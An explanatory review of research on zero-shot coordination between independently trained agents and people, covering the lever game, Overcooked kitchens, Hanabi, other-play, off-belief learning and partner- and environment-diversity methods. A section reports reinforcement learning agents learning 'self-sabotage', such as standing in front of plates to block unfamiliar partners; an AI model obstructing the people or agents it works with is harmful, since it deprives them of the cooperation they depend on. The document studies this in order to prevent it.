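An agent that expects perfect play can gain from an opponent's mistakes but lose from a partner's. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) give an example of each in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, an agent expects 3 points against a perfect opponent but gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, an agent expects 8 points because it assumes its partner will choose the best option, but the partner chooses badly and both get 1. A program that overestimates people can therefore still do well against them at chess, while the same error in a shared task lowers everyone's score.

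### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a small game to show how self-play can pick the wrong equilibrium. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, both receive its payoff. Otherwise, they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9.

A self-play agent settles on one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1, because it can always match its own copy. Chance events in training determine which one, so agents from two separate runs match with probability 1/9 and average about 0.11. Two agents that both pull the tenth lever get 0.9, yet self-play agents learn to avoid it because its reward is lower.

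The nine levers pay the same amount, so a player cannot work out which of them a stranger will choose. But any player can identify the only lever that pays 0.9. That makes it the better choice, and it would still be better if it paid only 0.12.

Hu and colleagues use this game to introduce *zero-shot coordination*, in which independently trained agents must cooperate at their first meeting. The designers can agree on a general learning rule beforehand, but they cannot train their agents together or agree on labels such as "lever 3".

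An agent should pull the tenth lever only if its partner also prepared for strangers. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent expecting partners from ordinary self-play should pull one of the other nine, because none of those partners will pull the tenth. Preparing for partners of unknown design is a different problem, called *ad hoc teamwork*.

### A simulated kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested whether self-play agents can work with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it on a plate. Both receive 20 points for each soup they serve.

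The researchers designed five kitchens, each difficult in a different way. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for different jobs. In Coordination Ring, the cooks must get past each other on a circular path. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter works better than carrying them around it.

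The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others by population-based training, with the agents in the population playing one another. For comparison, they recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, split the recordings into two sets, and trained a separate network on each set to imitate the players. A third kind of agent trained with the first network. The second network stood in for a human partner in the tests, so no agent had trained with the partner it was tested with.

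The self-play and population-trained agents both did very well when paired with agents trained the same way. When paired with the human stand-in, they had trouble matching even an agent that simply imitated people. The agent trained with a human model did better.

Part of the drop came from the stand-in's own mistakes, which limit what any partner can achieve. To measure that limit, the researchers trained another agent directly with the stand-in. This pair scored lower than two self-play agents together, but much higher than a self-play agent with the stand-in. Most of the self-play agents could therefore have cooperated better with the stand-in.

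In one example from Asymmetric Advantages, a human stands near a finished soup and a supply of plates, while the agent stands by a pot that needs another onion. The most efficient plan is for the human to fetch the onion and the agent to serve the soup, but the human goes for a plate instead. If the agent still expects the human to turn back for the onion, it heads for a plate too, and nobody fills the pot.

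In tests with real people, the agent trained with a human model again did better in most kitchens, but the differences were smaller and only some were statistically significant. A planning program, tested in two of the kitchens, worked well when it had an exact model of the stand-in's behavior, but it often got stuck when it used an inaccurate human model.

### Hanabi

Researchers often test cooperation in the card game Hanabi because its players can communicate only through a few restricted hints. The deck has five colours, with cards ranked 1 to 5, and the team must play each colour in order. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. On their turn, they can play a card, discard one, or use a shared token to point out all of the partner's cards of one colour or rank. If a player plays a card out of order, the team loses one of its three lives. A perfect score is 25.

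A hint can convey more than its literal meaning. If two players have agreed to point out green cards only when those cards can be played, then "these are green" also means "play these". A self-play pair can develop many such conventions, and a pair from another run may give the same hint a different meaning.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with a strong self-play method called SAD, using four slightly different network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other. In one pair, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

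### Other-play

Hu and colleagues proposed *other-play* to stop agents from relying on arbitrary labels. It uses the game's *symmetries*, which are ways to relabel the game without changing its rules or payoffs. Any reordering of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, as is any of the 120 reorderings of Hanabi's five colours.

Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest average score *J*(π¹, π²). Other-play instead maximises

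*J*_OP(π) = E_φ [*J*(π¹, φ(π²))],

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random, φ(π²) is the second player's policy with its labels changed accordingly, and E_φ is the average over these draws. In practice, each agent sees its own randomly relabelled version of the game in every training episode. An agent that always pulls lever 3 then meets a partner that pulls any of the nine with equal probability, and averages 0.11. An agent that pulls the tenth lever gets 0.9 every time, because no symmetry moves that lever.

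The researchers tested other-play in Hanabi, both by itself and with agents that also learned to predict whether their own cards were ready to play or safe to discard.

| Training method | Average with own copy | Average in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play greatly improved cross-play while barely lowering agents' scores with copies of themselves. But card prediction alone helped cross-play even more, although it does not use symmetries. Hu and colleagues think it encouraged agents to rely on the literal meaning of hints.

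Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of those games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% with the self-play agent. In this test, a team kept its points after losing its last life. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so a good cross-play score does not guarantee good play with people.

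#### What other-play leaves undecided

A designer has to give other-play a list of symmetries, and may overlook some. A simpler method may not need the list. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Forkel and colleagues that ordinary training with an unusually large entropy bonus gives the best Hanabi cross-play scores between runs that differ only in their random starting point. An agent loses some of this bonus when it favours one of several equal options.

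Agents can also form conventions that don't break any symmetry. One of Hu and colleagues' other-play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all colours alike, so relabelling the colours does not discourage it, but a stranger could not guess what the hint means.

Treutlein and colleagues found a more basic problem with other-play. Several incompatible policies can be equally good under it. In their two-round game, each player pulls one of two levers per round. The pair gets +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and each player sees the other's first choice before choosing again. The levers have no shared labels, so the players choose at random in the first round and match half the time. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching.

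Two players who both repeat their choice after a match, or both switch, earn an average total of 0.5 over the two rounds. They average zero in the first round. In the second, they earn +1 if they matched in the first and average zero if they didn't, because both then choose at random again. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always mismatch after a match, and their average total is −0.5. If half of all training runs learn each rule, randomly paired agents average zero.

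The researchers solved this by adding a tie-breaker. They trained up to 32 policies, used a randomly initialised network to give each one a number, and kept the policy with the highest number. Designers who use the same network then tend to pick compatible policies, and cross-play scores came close to the theoretical maximum. But Treutlein and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because agreeing on an arbitrary tie-breaker is much like agreeing on a convention, which the problem was meant to rule out.

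One proposal is to let designers share only general ideas, such as "repeat what worked", and no code or random numbers. This is closer to how human strangers coordinate, but it is harder to define precisely because the line between a general idea and an implementation detail is unclear.

### Off-belief learning

A later method controls how agents interpret each other's actions. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a game often called Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair earns 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal. She can also end the game and earn 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess and earn 0.5.

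Self-play agents learn to use the light, which earns 10 with a copy. But "on" means cat in some runs and dog in others. With a partner from another run, the signal is worth 10 or −10 with equal probability, so its average value is zero. Removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5 with any partner who guesses the animal it sees. (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that language models often choose an arbitrary signal here too.)

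*Off-belief learning* trains each agent to assume that all past actions came from a fixed policy π₀, but that everyone will use the new policy π₁ from now on. If π₀ chooses at random, the agents reason as follows:

1. Bob sees the light on. A random Alice would have switched it on as often for a cat as for a dog, so the light tells him nothing.
2. Guessing would average zero, so Bob declines to guess and takes 0.5.
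3. Alice expects this, so the light is worth 0.5 to her and ending the game is worth 1.
4. If she removes the barrier, Bob sees the animal whatever he believes about her. That is worth 5, so she removes it.

The assumptions about past and future have to differ. If Alice expected Bob to act at random in the future as well, paying to show him the animal would be a waste, so she would end the game. In the researchers' tests, a method that trains against random partners learned to do this.

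In general, the value of a situation to an agent that has observed τ is

*V*(τ) = E_{*h* ∼ *B*₀(τ)} [*V*₁(*h*)].

Here *h* is a possible full history of the game, including what the agent could not see. *B*₀(τ) gives the probability of each history if everyone has followed π₀, and *V*₁(*h*) is the average future score if everyone follows π₁ from then on.

Hu and colleagues prove that in games where players take turns, this procedure has a unique solution once π₀ and the amount of randomness in the policy are fixed, so separate runs should reach the same policy. If π₀ is random, that policy is *grounded*, meaning it relies only on what hints and observations literally reveal.

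#### Adding conventions one level at a time

A purely grounded player misses useful clues. For example, a partner that avoids a move that looks good probably knows something that makes the move bad. The first trained policy therefore served as π₀ for a second, the second for a third, and so on. An agent at level 2 interprets its partner's actions as those of a sensible level-1 player. Conventions can then develop, but they should do so in the same order in every run.

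The Hanabi results include a test with a network that imitates human players.

| Training method | With own copy | Cross-play | With the human imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

At level 1, teams scored nearly 21 points in Hanabi without conventions. At level 4, agents paired with copies of themselves scored almost as high as other-play agents did with theirs, and they lost little in cross-play. Scores with the human imitation also rose at each level, but only slightly after level 2. Scores with an agent that signalled mainly through ranks, however, fell from 15.99 at level 2 to 14.46 at level 4.

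Higher levels also depend more on conventions, as intended. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) reports that a measure of this dependence rose from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5.

A method that produces a unique solution can still produce a poor one. In the lever game, both players act simultaneously, so the designer must first convert it into a turn-based game in which the second player cannot see the first player's choice. The second player assumes that the first chose at random, which makes each of the nine equal levers worth 0.1 and the tenth only 0.09, so the second player picks evenly among the nine. The first player then does the same, and they average 0.11. Other-play easily finds the 0.9 lever, so neither method replaces the other.

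### A rival diagnosis: unfamiliar situations

Two agents may fail together even if their conventions don't clash. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that the policies in a self-play run determine which situations come up during training. A stranger produces different ones, and a network can behave unpredictably in situations it has never seen. A cook that has always found plates on the same counter may stop working when its partner leaves one somewhere else.

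In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the main problem in the original Overcooked kitchens. They first isolate it in a variant of Cat and Dog. Alice sees the animal and presses any one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. The number is odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button she presses, so Bob can always guess correctly without any prior agreement between them.

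Self-play agents still failed in cross-play, where they were paired with partners from other training runs. Each Alice had settled on particular buttons, so the Bob trained with her had never learned what the bulbs for the other buttons meant. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

#### Testing the diagnosis

To test the idea in the kitchens, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately. They repeatedly paired these agents with one another, saved every tenth situation from the games, and started later self-play games from the saved situations. Each agent still learned only with its own copy, but it now practised in situations that strangers had created. The table gives the average scores.

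| Kitchen | Self-play: own copy | Self-play: cross-play | Added situations: own copy | Added situations: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already worked well together. In the other three, cross-play improved a great deal, which is strong evidence that unfamiliar situations caused much of the failure. They did not cause all of it in every kitchen, though. The gap between the two scores almost disappeared in Forced Coordination, but it shrank only from 118 to 71 points in Coordination Ring and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit.

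The test is also somewhat biased towards the diagnosis. The added situations came from games among the same ten agents that the researchers later paired for testing, so the agents had practised for those particular partners. All ten also drew situations from one shared collection, which could have led them to form similar habits. Testing them with agents from outside the group would show how much this affected the results.

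Gessler and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with people, who may have their own conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that 25 people playing in Coordination Ring followed several different conventions. The study's most successful agent had learned more than one human-like convention and could also handle departures from them. This suggests that both explanations apply in the kitchen where the largest gap remained.

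#### Kitchens that require communication

In the original game, both cooks can see everything, so neither has to tell the other anything. Gessler and colleagues therefore built OvercookedV2, in which cooks see only nearby squares and the required recipe changes. In the new kitchens they designed, only one cook can see the recipe:

- In Grounded Coordination, that cook can pay to press a button that shows the recipe to the other, much like removing the barrier in Cat and Dog.
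- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct.
- In Demo Cook, the other cook has to work out the recipe from the ingredients its partner uses.

The table shows the results in the simpler version of each. Scores can be negative because a wrong delivery can cost points.

| Kitchen | Self-play: own copy | Self-play: cross-play | Added situations: cross-play | Other-play: cross-play |
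|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 |
| Demo Cook | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 |

Adding situations still helped, especially in Demo Cook, but agents scored far lower in cross-play than with copies of themselves. Self-play agents had developed private signals, such as putting an ingredient on a certain counter, that strangers could not understand. Training with a population of partners gave the best cross-play score in Grounded Coordination, but it was still low, at 46 points. The researchers expect off-belief learning to do well in this kitchen because agents trained that way should learn to use the button, but they did not test it.

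### When partners must form a convention during the game

In some tasks, the players need an arbitrary convention, so avoiding such conventions is not enough. In a simple example from Ni and colleagues, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 in each of 16 rounds and sends Bob one of four signals, A to D. Bob earns 1 point for guessing the number correctly, loses 1 for a wrong guess, and gets nothing for declining to guess. He learns the true number after every round.

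The signals have no built-in meaning, so if Bob never relies on conventions, he always declines and scores zero. If he declines only when a signal is new, and otherwise assumes it means what it meant before, he can expect about 12 points, provided Alice is consistent and each number is equally likely. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that off-belief learning lacks this human ability to establish conventions during a game.

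#### Coordinating through attention

Benintendi and colleagues propose a different signal, based on how people follow each other's gaze. Each agent's network produces an *attention map*, a grid showing which parts of the image the network weights most. In their method, called MATE, each agent receives its partner's map from the previous step. Training combines other-play with an extra objective that rewards an agent for attending to the objects its partner is about to attend to.

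The first test of MATE was a game where two players must pick the same card out of five. The players have seven steps to prepare and then choose privately. Other-play agents stayed at the chance level of 20%, because removing colour and position conventions left them nothing to coordinate on. MATE agents matched 87% of the time with their own copies and 82% in cross-play.

All three parts of the method were necessary. Without other-play, agents matched perfectly with their copies but only by chance with strangers. When either the partner's map or the extra objective was removed, they did no better than chance.

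This comparison favors MATE, however, because its agents received information about their partner during the seven steps. The other-play agents received none, so no training method could have helped them match more often. Results in richer games are more informative because all agents can see at least some of what their partner does. In a game where two agents must collect apples together within a short time, MATE scored 0.446 in cross-play and ordinary self-play scored 0.229.

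In Demo Cook, MATE averaged 132 in cross-play, compared with 117 for other-play and 104 for self-play. Gessler and colleagues had reported only 47 for other-play in the same kitchen. Benintendi and colleagues attribute their higher other-play score to centring each agent's view on itself. The original view showed where the agent was in the kitchen, and agents had developed conventions tied to fixed positions. Other-play did nothing to discourage those conventions because the designer had overlooked a symmetry and swapped only the ingredients' labels.

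MATE needs a program that identifies the relevant objects during training, and agents that can exchange attention maps when they meet. Two companies' robots could exchange maps only if their designers had agreed on a format beforehand. A person could not supply such a map directly, although a camera that tracks their gaze might provide something similar. Benintendi and colleagues have so far tested MATE only with artificial agents.

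## Training with varied partners and varied environments

Other-play and off-belief learning are designed to stop agents from forming arbitrary conventions. Another approach allows conventions but trains an agent with many partners whose conventions differ, before pairing it with an unfamiliar one. A more recent approach keeps the single partner of ordinary self-play but varies the environment.

### Fictitious co-play

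When a population of agents all train with one another in a common-payoff game, they tend to drift towards one way of playing, because each agent scores higher when it fits in with the others. Training such a population is therefore an unreliable way to get varied partners, even though it is the obvious one.

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by training each partner separately. Its method, *fictitious co-play* (FCP), has two stages. The first two steps below produce the partners, and the last two train the *cooperator*, the agent that the designer will use.

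1. Train several agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point and without contact with the others.
2. Keep three copies of each agent: the untrained network, a version that earns about half the final reward, and the finished agent.
3. Freeze all the copies so that they stop learning.
4. Train the cooperator in games with partners drawn at random from the copies.

The finished agents supply a range of conventions. Freezing them means only the cooperator can adapt. If a partner kept learning, it could adapt to the cooperator too, and the two might settle on a new private convention. The cooperator's network has a memory, so it can use what has happened so far in a game to work out what kind of partner it has.

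The name comes from fictitious self-play, but here the past versions stand in for less skilled partners instead of preventing cycles.

#### Why weak partners help

Strouse and colleagues trained 32 self-play agents in the five Overcooked kitchens, which gave them 96 partners. They tested cooperators with three groups of unfamiliar partners: a network that imitated people, 60 self-play agents of varying skill, and untrained networks. The table shows the average number of soups per game.

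| Partners during training | Human imitation | Varied self-play agents | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished agents and earlier copies | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Finished agents only, with four network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Earlier copies and four network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Removing the earlier copies more than halved the score with the human imitation. Varying the network design made up for part of the loss, but added nothing when the earlier copies were present. The earlier copies also take no extra training, since every self-play run produces them.

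A likely reason is that a cooperator trained only with experts learns to rely on them. If it leaves the last ingredient to a partner who never brings one, the soup never cooks. With an untrained partner, the cooperator learns to finish such jobs itself and to walk around someone who is standing still. These skills are useful with people, who moved in relatively few time steps in the human study.

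Training with more partners also helped, up to a point. When paired with the human imitation, cooperators averaged 8.4 soups after training with four self-play agents and their earlier copies, 9.1 with eight, and 10.6 with 32. With 128 they averaged 10.8, but that increase is within the normal variation between runs.

#### The human study

In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained in different ways. Teams with an FCP agent delivered more soups on average than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population trained together, or an agent trained with a network that imitated people. After every two games, participants said which partner they preferred. They preferred FCP to each alternative, though the preference over the agent trained with the imitation network was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047).

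The recordings suggest why. The FCP agent moved in 35% of time steps, more than the other agents, so it probably got stuck behind people less often. In kitchens with two pots, it used both about equally, as people did, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one.

The study is weaker evidence that human data are unnecessary, because the model used to imitate humans in training had learned from only half the recordings of five games per kitchen. A more accurate model might have produced a better cooperator.

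### Making partners differ on purpose

Separate training runs sometimes arrive at the same convention. If most of them learn to walk clockwise around a kitchen, the cooperator gets little practice with partners that walk the other way. Designers can therefore change the partners' training to encourage variety.

One method, *maximum entropy population-based training* (MEP), adds a bonus for the entropy of the population's average policy. Suppose one partner always turns left at a junction and another always turns right. Each policy has zero entropy, but their average is an even split, which has the highest entropy possible. But the bonus is just as high if both partners turn left or right at random, even though their policies are then identical.

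Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, measured diversity in a way that corrects for this. With *N* partners, policies πⱼ and average policy π̄, their measure is

*H*(π̄) − (1/*N*) Σ *H*(πⱼ),

averaged over many situations. Subtracting the partners' own randomness gives zero for the two random walkers. Across the five Overcooked kitchens, MEP populations scored 0.336 and FCP populations 0.309. But in Forced Coordination, the most similar pair of MEP partners differed by only 0.005, so the bonus can leave near-duplicates in the population.

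Both measures compare actions, and partners who act differently may still need the same help. *Adversarial diversity* compares scores instead. It trains each partner *i* to maximise

*U*(πᵢ, πᵢ) − λ × (average of *U*(πᵢ, πⱼ) over the other partners *j*),

where *U* is the score of a pair and λ sets the weight of the second term. Suppose one walker in the corridor always steps left, and λ is 0.25. A second walker who also steps left gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If it steps right, it still scores 1 with its own copy but −1 with the first walker, so it gets 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The objective therefore leads it to learn the other convention.

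### Partners that sabotage each other

An easier way to score badly with another agent is to refuse to cooperate. An agent can learn to play normally with a copy of itself, recognise an outsider by its unfamiliar behaviour, and obstruct it. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this *self-sabotage*, because the saboteur lowers its own reward too. Such a partner is useless for training, since nothing the cooperator does will improve the result.

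Sabotage can arise even when agents cannot recognise each other. In this one-round game from the same work, both players receive the number shown.

| | Column player: C | Column player: D | Column player: E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player: A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Row player: B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Two teams could use the conventions A–C and B–E. Each team would score 1, and mixed pairs would score 0. If the first team's column player switches from C to D, its own team loses 0.1, but a mixed pair of B and D gets −1 instead of 0. With λ = 0.25, the total objective rises by 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15, so training favours the switch. Yet D is worse than C whatever the row player does, so a sensible partner would never choose it.

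#### Mixed play

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* introduces CoMeDi, a method meant to keep an agent from telling whether its partner is a copy of itself or an outsider. It uses *mixed play*, which makes the situations the agent meets with each kind of partner as similar as possible. An agent that cannot tell the two apart would risk hurting its own team if it tried to sabotage outsiders. But mixed play does not help in the one-round game above, because neither player sees anything before choosing.

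Lauffer and colleagues also found sabotage in richer games. The table shows average scores in Cramped Room.

| Method | With own copy | With the other partner |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with rational policy gradient | 240 | 240 |

The scores of 1.25 and 2 came from agents standing in front of the plates so that their partner could not serve any soup, rather than from very different conventions. In a coin-collecting game, the researchers added a square where both players lost 0.1 points for every time step that either spent on it. CoMeDi agents learned to use this square when they played with outsiders.

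Researchers promoting a rival method ran these tests. Sabotage evidently does not ruin every CoMeDi population, because an agent trained with CoMeDi was the most successful in the 2023 study with 25 people.

#### Rational policy gradient

The rival method requires each partner to be *rational*, meaning that its policy is a best response to at least one possible co-player. This rules out D in the table above but allows both A–C and B–E.

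To enforce the rule, *rational policy gradient* gives each partner a helper called a *manipulator*. The partner tries only to score well with its manipulator. The manipulator is responsible for making the partners different, and it can do so only by influencing what its partner learns, using the kind of opponent shaping introduced with LOLA. Each round of training works like this:

1. A trial copy of each partner takes a learning step towards a higher score with its manipulator.
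2. The trial copies play one another, and the diversity objective scores the results.
3. Each manipulator changes its policy in the direction that would have improved this score through the partner's learning step.
4. The real partners take a learning step with the updated manipulators.

In the corridor, a manipulator that steps right teaches its partner to step right too. In the one-round game, no manipulator can teach its partner to choose D, because C always scores higher. After training, the designer discards the manipulators.

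A manipulator could exploit this method by behaving so oddly that its partner never learns to handle normal situations and then fails with everyone else. The researchers therefore added a small amount of training with the other partners.

The result in Cramped Room suggests that this kitchen has few incompatible ways to cook, since partners without an incentive to sabotage worked well together. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, which allow several conventions, agents trained with the new method scored higher in cross-play than self-play agents did.

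The method can also find weaknesses in a finished agent. An ordinary adversary can always hurt a teammate by doing nothing, which reveals little about the teammate. Adding the rationality rule exposed a more specific weakness in a self-play agent in Cramped Room, which relied on its partner moving clockwise. When the adversary moved anticlockwise, which is also a reasonable way to play, the pair's score fell from 240 to 4.6.

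Training took roughly three times as long as with ordinary adversarial diversity, which took about twice as long as self-play. There is no proof that the method always produces rational policies, and Lauffer and colleagues did not test it with people.

### Larger populations

A designer can also get more variety by training more partners, but each one normally needs its own network and store of past games. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ScaPT, a method that puts the whole population into one network. The partners share most of the network, including its memory, and each has a small part of its own that chooses actions.

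Sharing so much makes it easy for the partners to become identical. Without an extra incentive to differ, they soon chose the same action in almost every situation. ScaPT therefore rewards them for acting differently when they observe the same thing. Making this reward ten times as large did not increase variety further and made the partners play worse.

The researchers tested the method in five-player Hanabi with 40 unfamiliar agents trained by ordinary self-play methods. They compared it with MEP and TrajeDi, a method that encourages partners to produce different sequences of play, using the same shared network for both. The table shows average scores out of 25.

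| Partners in the population | TrajeDi | MEP | ScaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 9.9 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| 15 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 9.1 |

All three methods did better with eight partners than with either two or 15. Hui and colleagues suggest that each method has its own best population size. Another possible explanation for the drop at 15 is that training always lasted 500 rounds, so each partner got less practice in a larger population. That would fit the results for FCP, where every partner gets its own full training run and scores levelled off without falling.

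On a computer with limited memory, the usual version of MEP had room for only one partner and scored 6.7, while ScaPT scored 11.4. With the shared network and eight partners, MEP scored 10.5. Most of ScaPT's advantage on that computer therefore came from fitting in more partners rather than from how it makes them differ.

### Varying the environment instead

A cooperator trained with many partners in one kitchen may still fail in another, and the designer would then have to train a new population for every kitchen. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tried the opposite approach, *cross-environment cooperation* (CEC), in which an agent trains only with a copy of itself but in a new layout every game.

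The first experiments used a small game called Dual Destination. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and must stand on different green squares. Each time step costs 1 point, and they earn 3 points for every step they spend on the right squares. In the fixed layout, both squares are equally far from both agents, so the agents have to settle who goes where. An agent that always responds perfectly loses 3 points in the three steps it takes to get into place, then gains a net 2 points on each of the remaining 97 steps. Its score is 194 − 3 = 191 points out of 200, or 0.955.

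CEC agents trained with random positions for the agents and squares, but never in the fixed layout. In cross-play, they still scored 0.931 in the fixed layout and 0.966 in 100 other new layouts. Ordinary self-play agents did poorly with unfamiliar partners even in the fixed layout, where they had trained. FCP agents did better there but failed when the squares moved.

#### Why varied layouts might prevent conventions

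In a fixed layout, a self-play agent can learn a rule such as "red goes up and blue goes down". When the squares move every game, this rule often sends both agents the long way round, and it can't be applied if neither square is above the other. A rule such as "take the square that your partner isn't heading for" works in any layout, so agents trained in separate runs are more likely to learn it. Changing layouts also exposes the agent to more situations during training, which should help with the unfamiliar ones that Gessler and colleagues blamed for many failures in Overcooked.

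But varied layouts discourage only conventions that depend on a particular place. A rule such as "if both squares are equally good, take the one on the left" works in any layout, and another training run may learn to take the one on the right. Jha and colleagues tested a harder version of the game with two green and two pink squares, where the agents could earn points by occupying both squares of either colour. In the fixed layout, CEC's cross-play score was 0.404, higher than the 0.251 for a population method and 0.083 for self-play, but far below the 0.931 in the original game. The agents had more equally good plans to choose from, which may have caused much of this drop, although the new task could also be harder to learn.

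#### Generated kitchens

For Overcooked, the researchers built a program that generates kitchens:

1. It takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and removes everything else.
2. It places onions, plates, a pot and a serving point where the cooks can use them.
3. It adds a second set of these objects in random places along the walls.
4. It picks starting positions for the cooks and sometimes turns the kitchen by 90 degrees.

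The program can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. The researchers excluded the original five from the CEC agents' training, but these agents still had higher average cross-play scores in those five than agents trained there by self-play, FCP or E3T. (In E3T, a form of self-play, the partner sometimes acts at random and the agent learns to predict its partner's actions.) In 100 newly generated kitchens, FCP and E3T agents scored zero.

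The new kitchens have the same five wall plans as CEC's training kitchens, with the objects in different places. The results therefore do not show how CEC agents would do in a kitchen with a new floor plan.

Eighty people then played with the agents in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The FCP and E3T agents had trained in these kitchens, and the CEC agents had not. Teams with CEC agents still scored higher than teams with FCP agents, though teams with E3T agents scored highest. But people gave the CEC agents better ratings, including for adapting to them and being less frustrating, and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC agents sometimes gave way to a person even when this meant serving fewer soups.

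### Combining both kinds of variety

Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches in *cross-environment co-play* (CECP). They first trained self-play agents separately on generated kitchens and kept early, middle and late copies of each. They then froze these partners and trained a cooperator with them, again on generated kitchens. The main experiments used six partners, with three copies of each.

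The cooperator now has to cope with a new partner and a new kitchen at the same time. To help it, the researchers also train its network to predict the game's next state from what it has observed and the action it is about to take. The next state also depends on the partner's move, so the network can predict well only if it learns something about how the partner behaves. Cross-play scores fell when the researchers removed the prediction task.

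#### New partners in new places

The clearest evidence for combining the two kinds of variety comes from a foraging game with two goals, in which two agents are rewarded only if both reach the same goal and stay there. Self-play and FCP agents failed when the goals moved to new positions. CEC agents handled new positions well with a familiar partner, but when the partner was also new, they scored only about half as much as CECP agents.

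The researchers also found that self-play agents trained on varied kitchens still developed different conventions. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some set off clockwise with an onion and others anticlockwise.

#### Adapting to a partner's skill

A simple statistical test on the cooperator's internal activity could identify its partner as an early, middle or late copy, with accuracy that rose as the game went on. The cooperator also acted on this information. For example, when the nearer pot in Coordination Ring has one onion and the other has two, the cooperator usually puts its onion in the nearer pot if its partner is skilled, since the partner can be expected to bring another. With a weak partner, the cooperator more often fills the other pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

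Seventy-three people each played one game with each of six kinds of agent, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Teams with CECP scored highest, ahead of CEC, FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and a method called PACE. People also rated CECP as more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

### Where the two studies disagree

Jha and colleagues concluded that varying the environment can help agents cooperate with strangers more than varying their partners does. When they combined the two by training E3T agents on generated kitchens, the average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding partner variety improved on CEC in every test they report.

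The studies varied partners in different ways. E3T's partner acted at random half the time, so an agent could learn less from it. Each of CECP's partners had a consistent way of playing that the cooperator could recognise. Jha and colleagues also thought that their combined agent needed a larger network or more training, because its training reward was only about half of CEC's. Learning to predict probably doesn't explain the difference by itself, because E3T also predicts its partner's actions.

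CECP also used more training than CEC. Each agent trained for 3 billion time steps, so CECP's six partners and one cooperator took 21 billion in total, while a CEC agent took 3 billion. The researchers did not test whether CEC would perform as well as CECP with seven times as much training, or with a larger network and the same prediction task.

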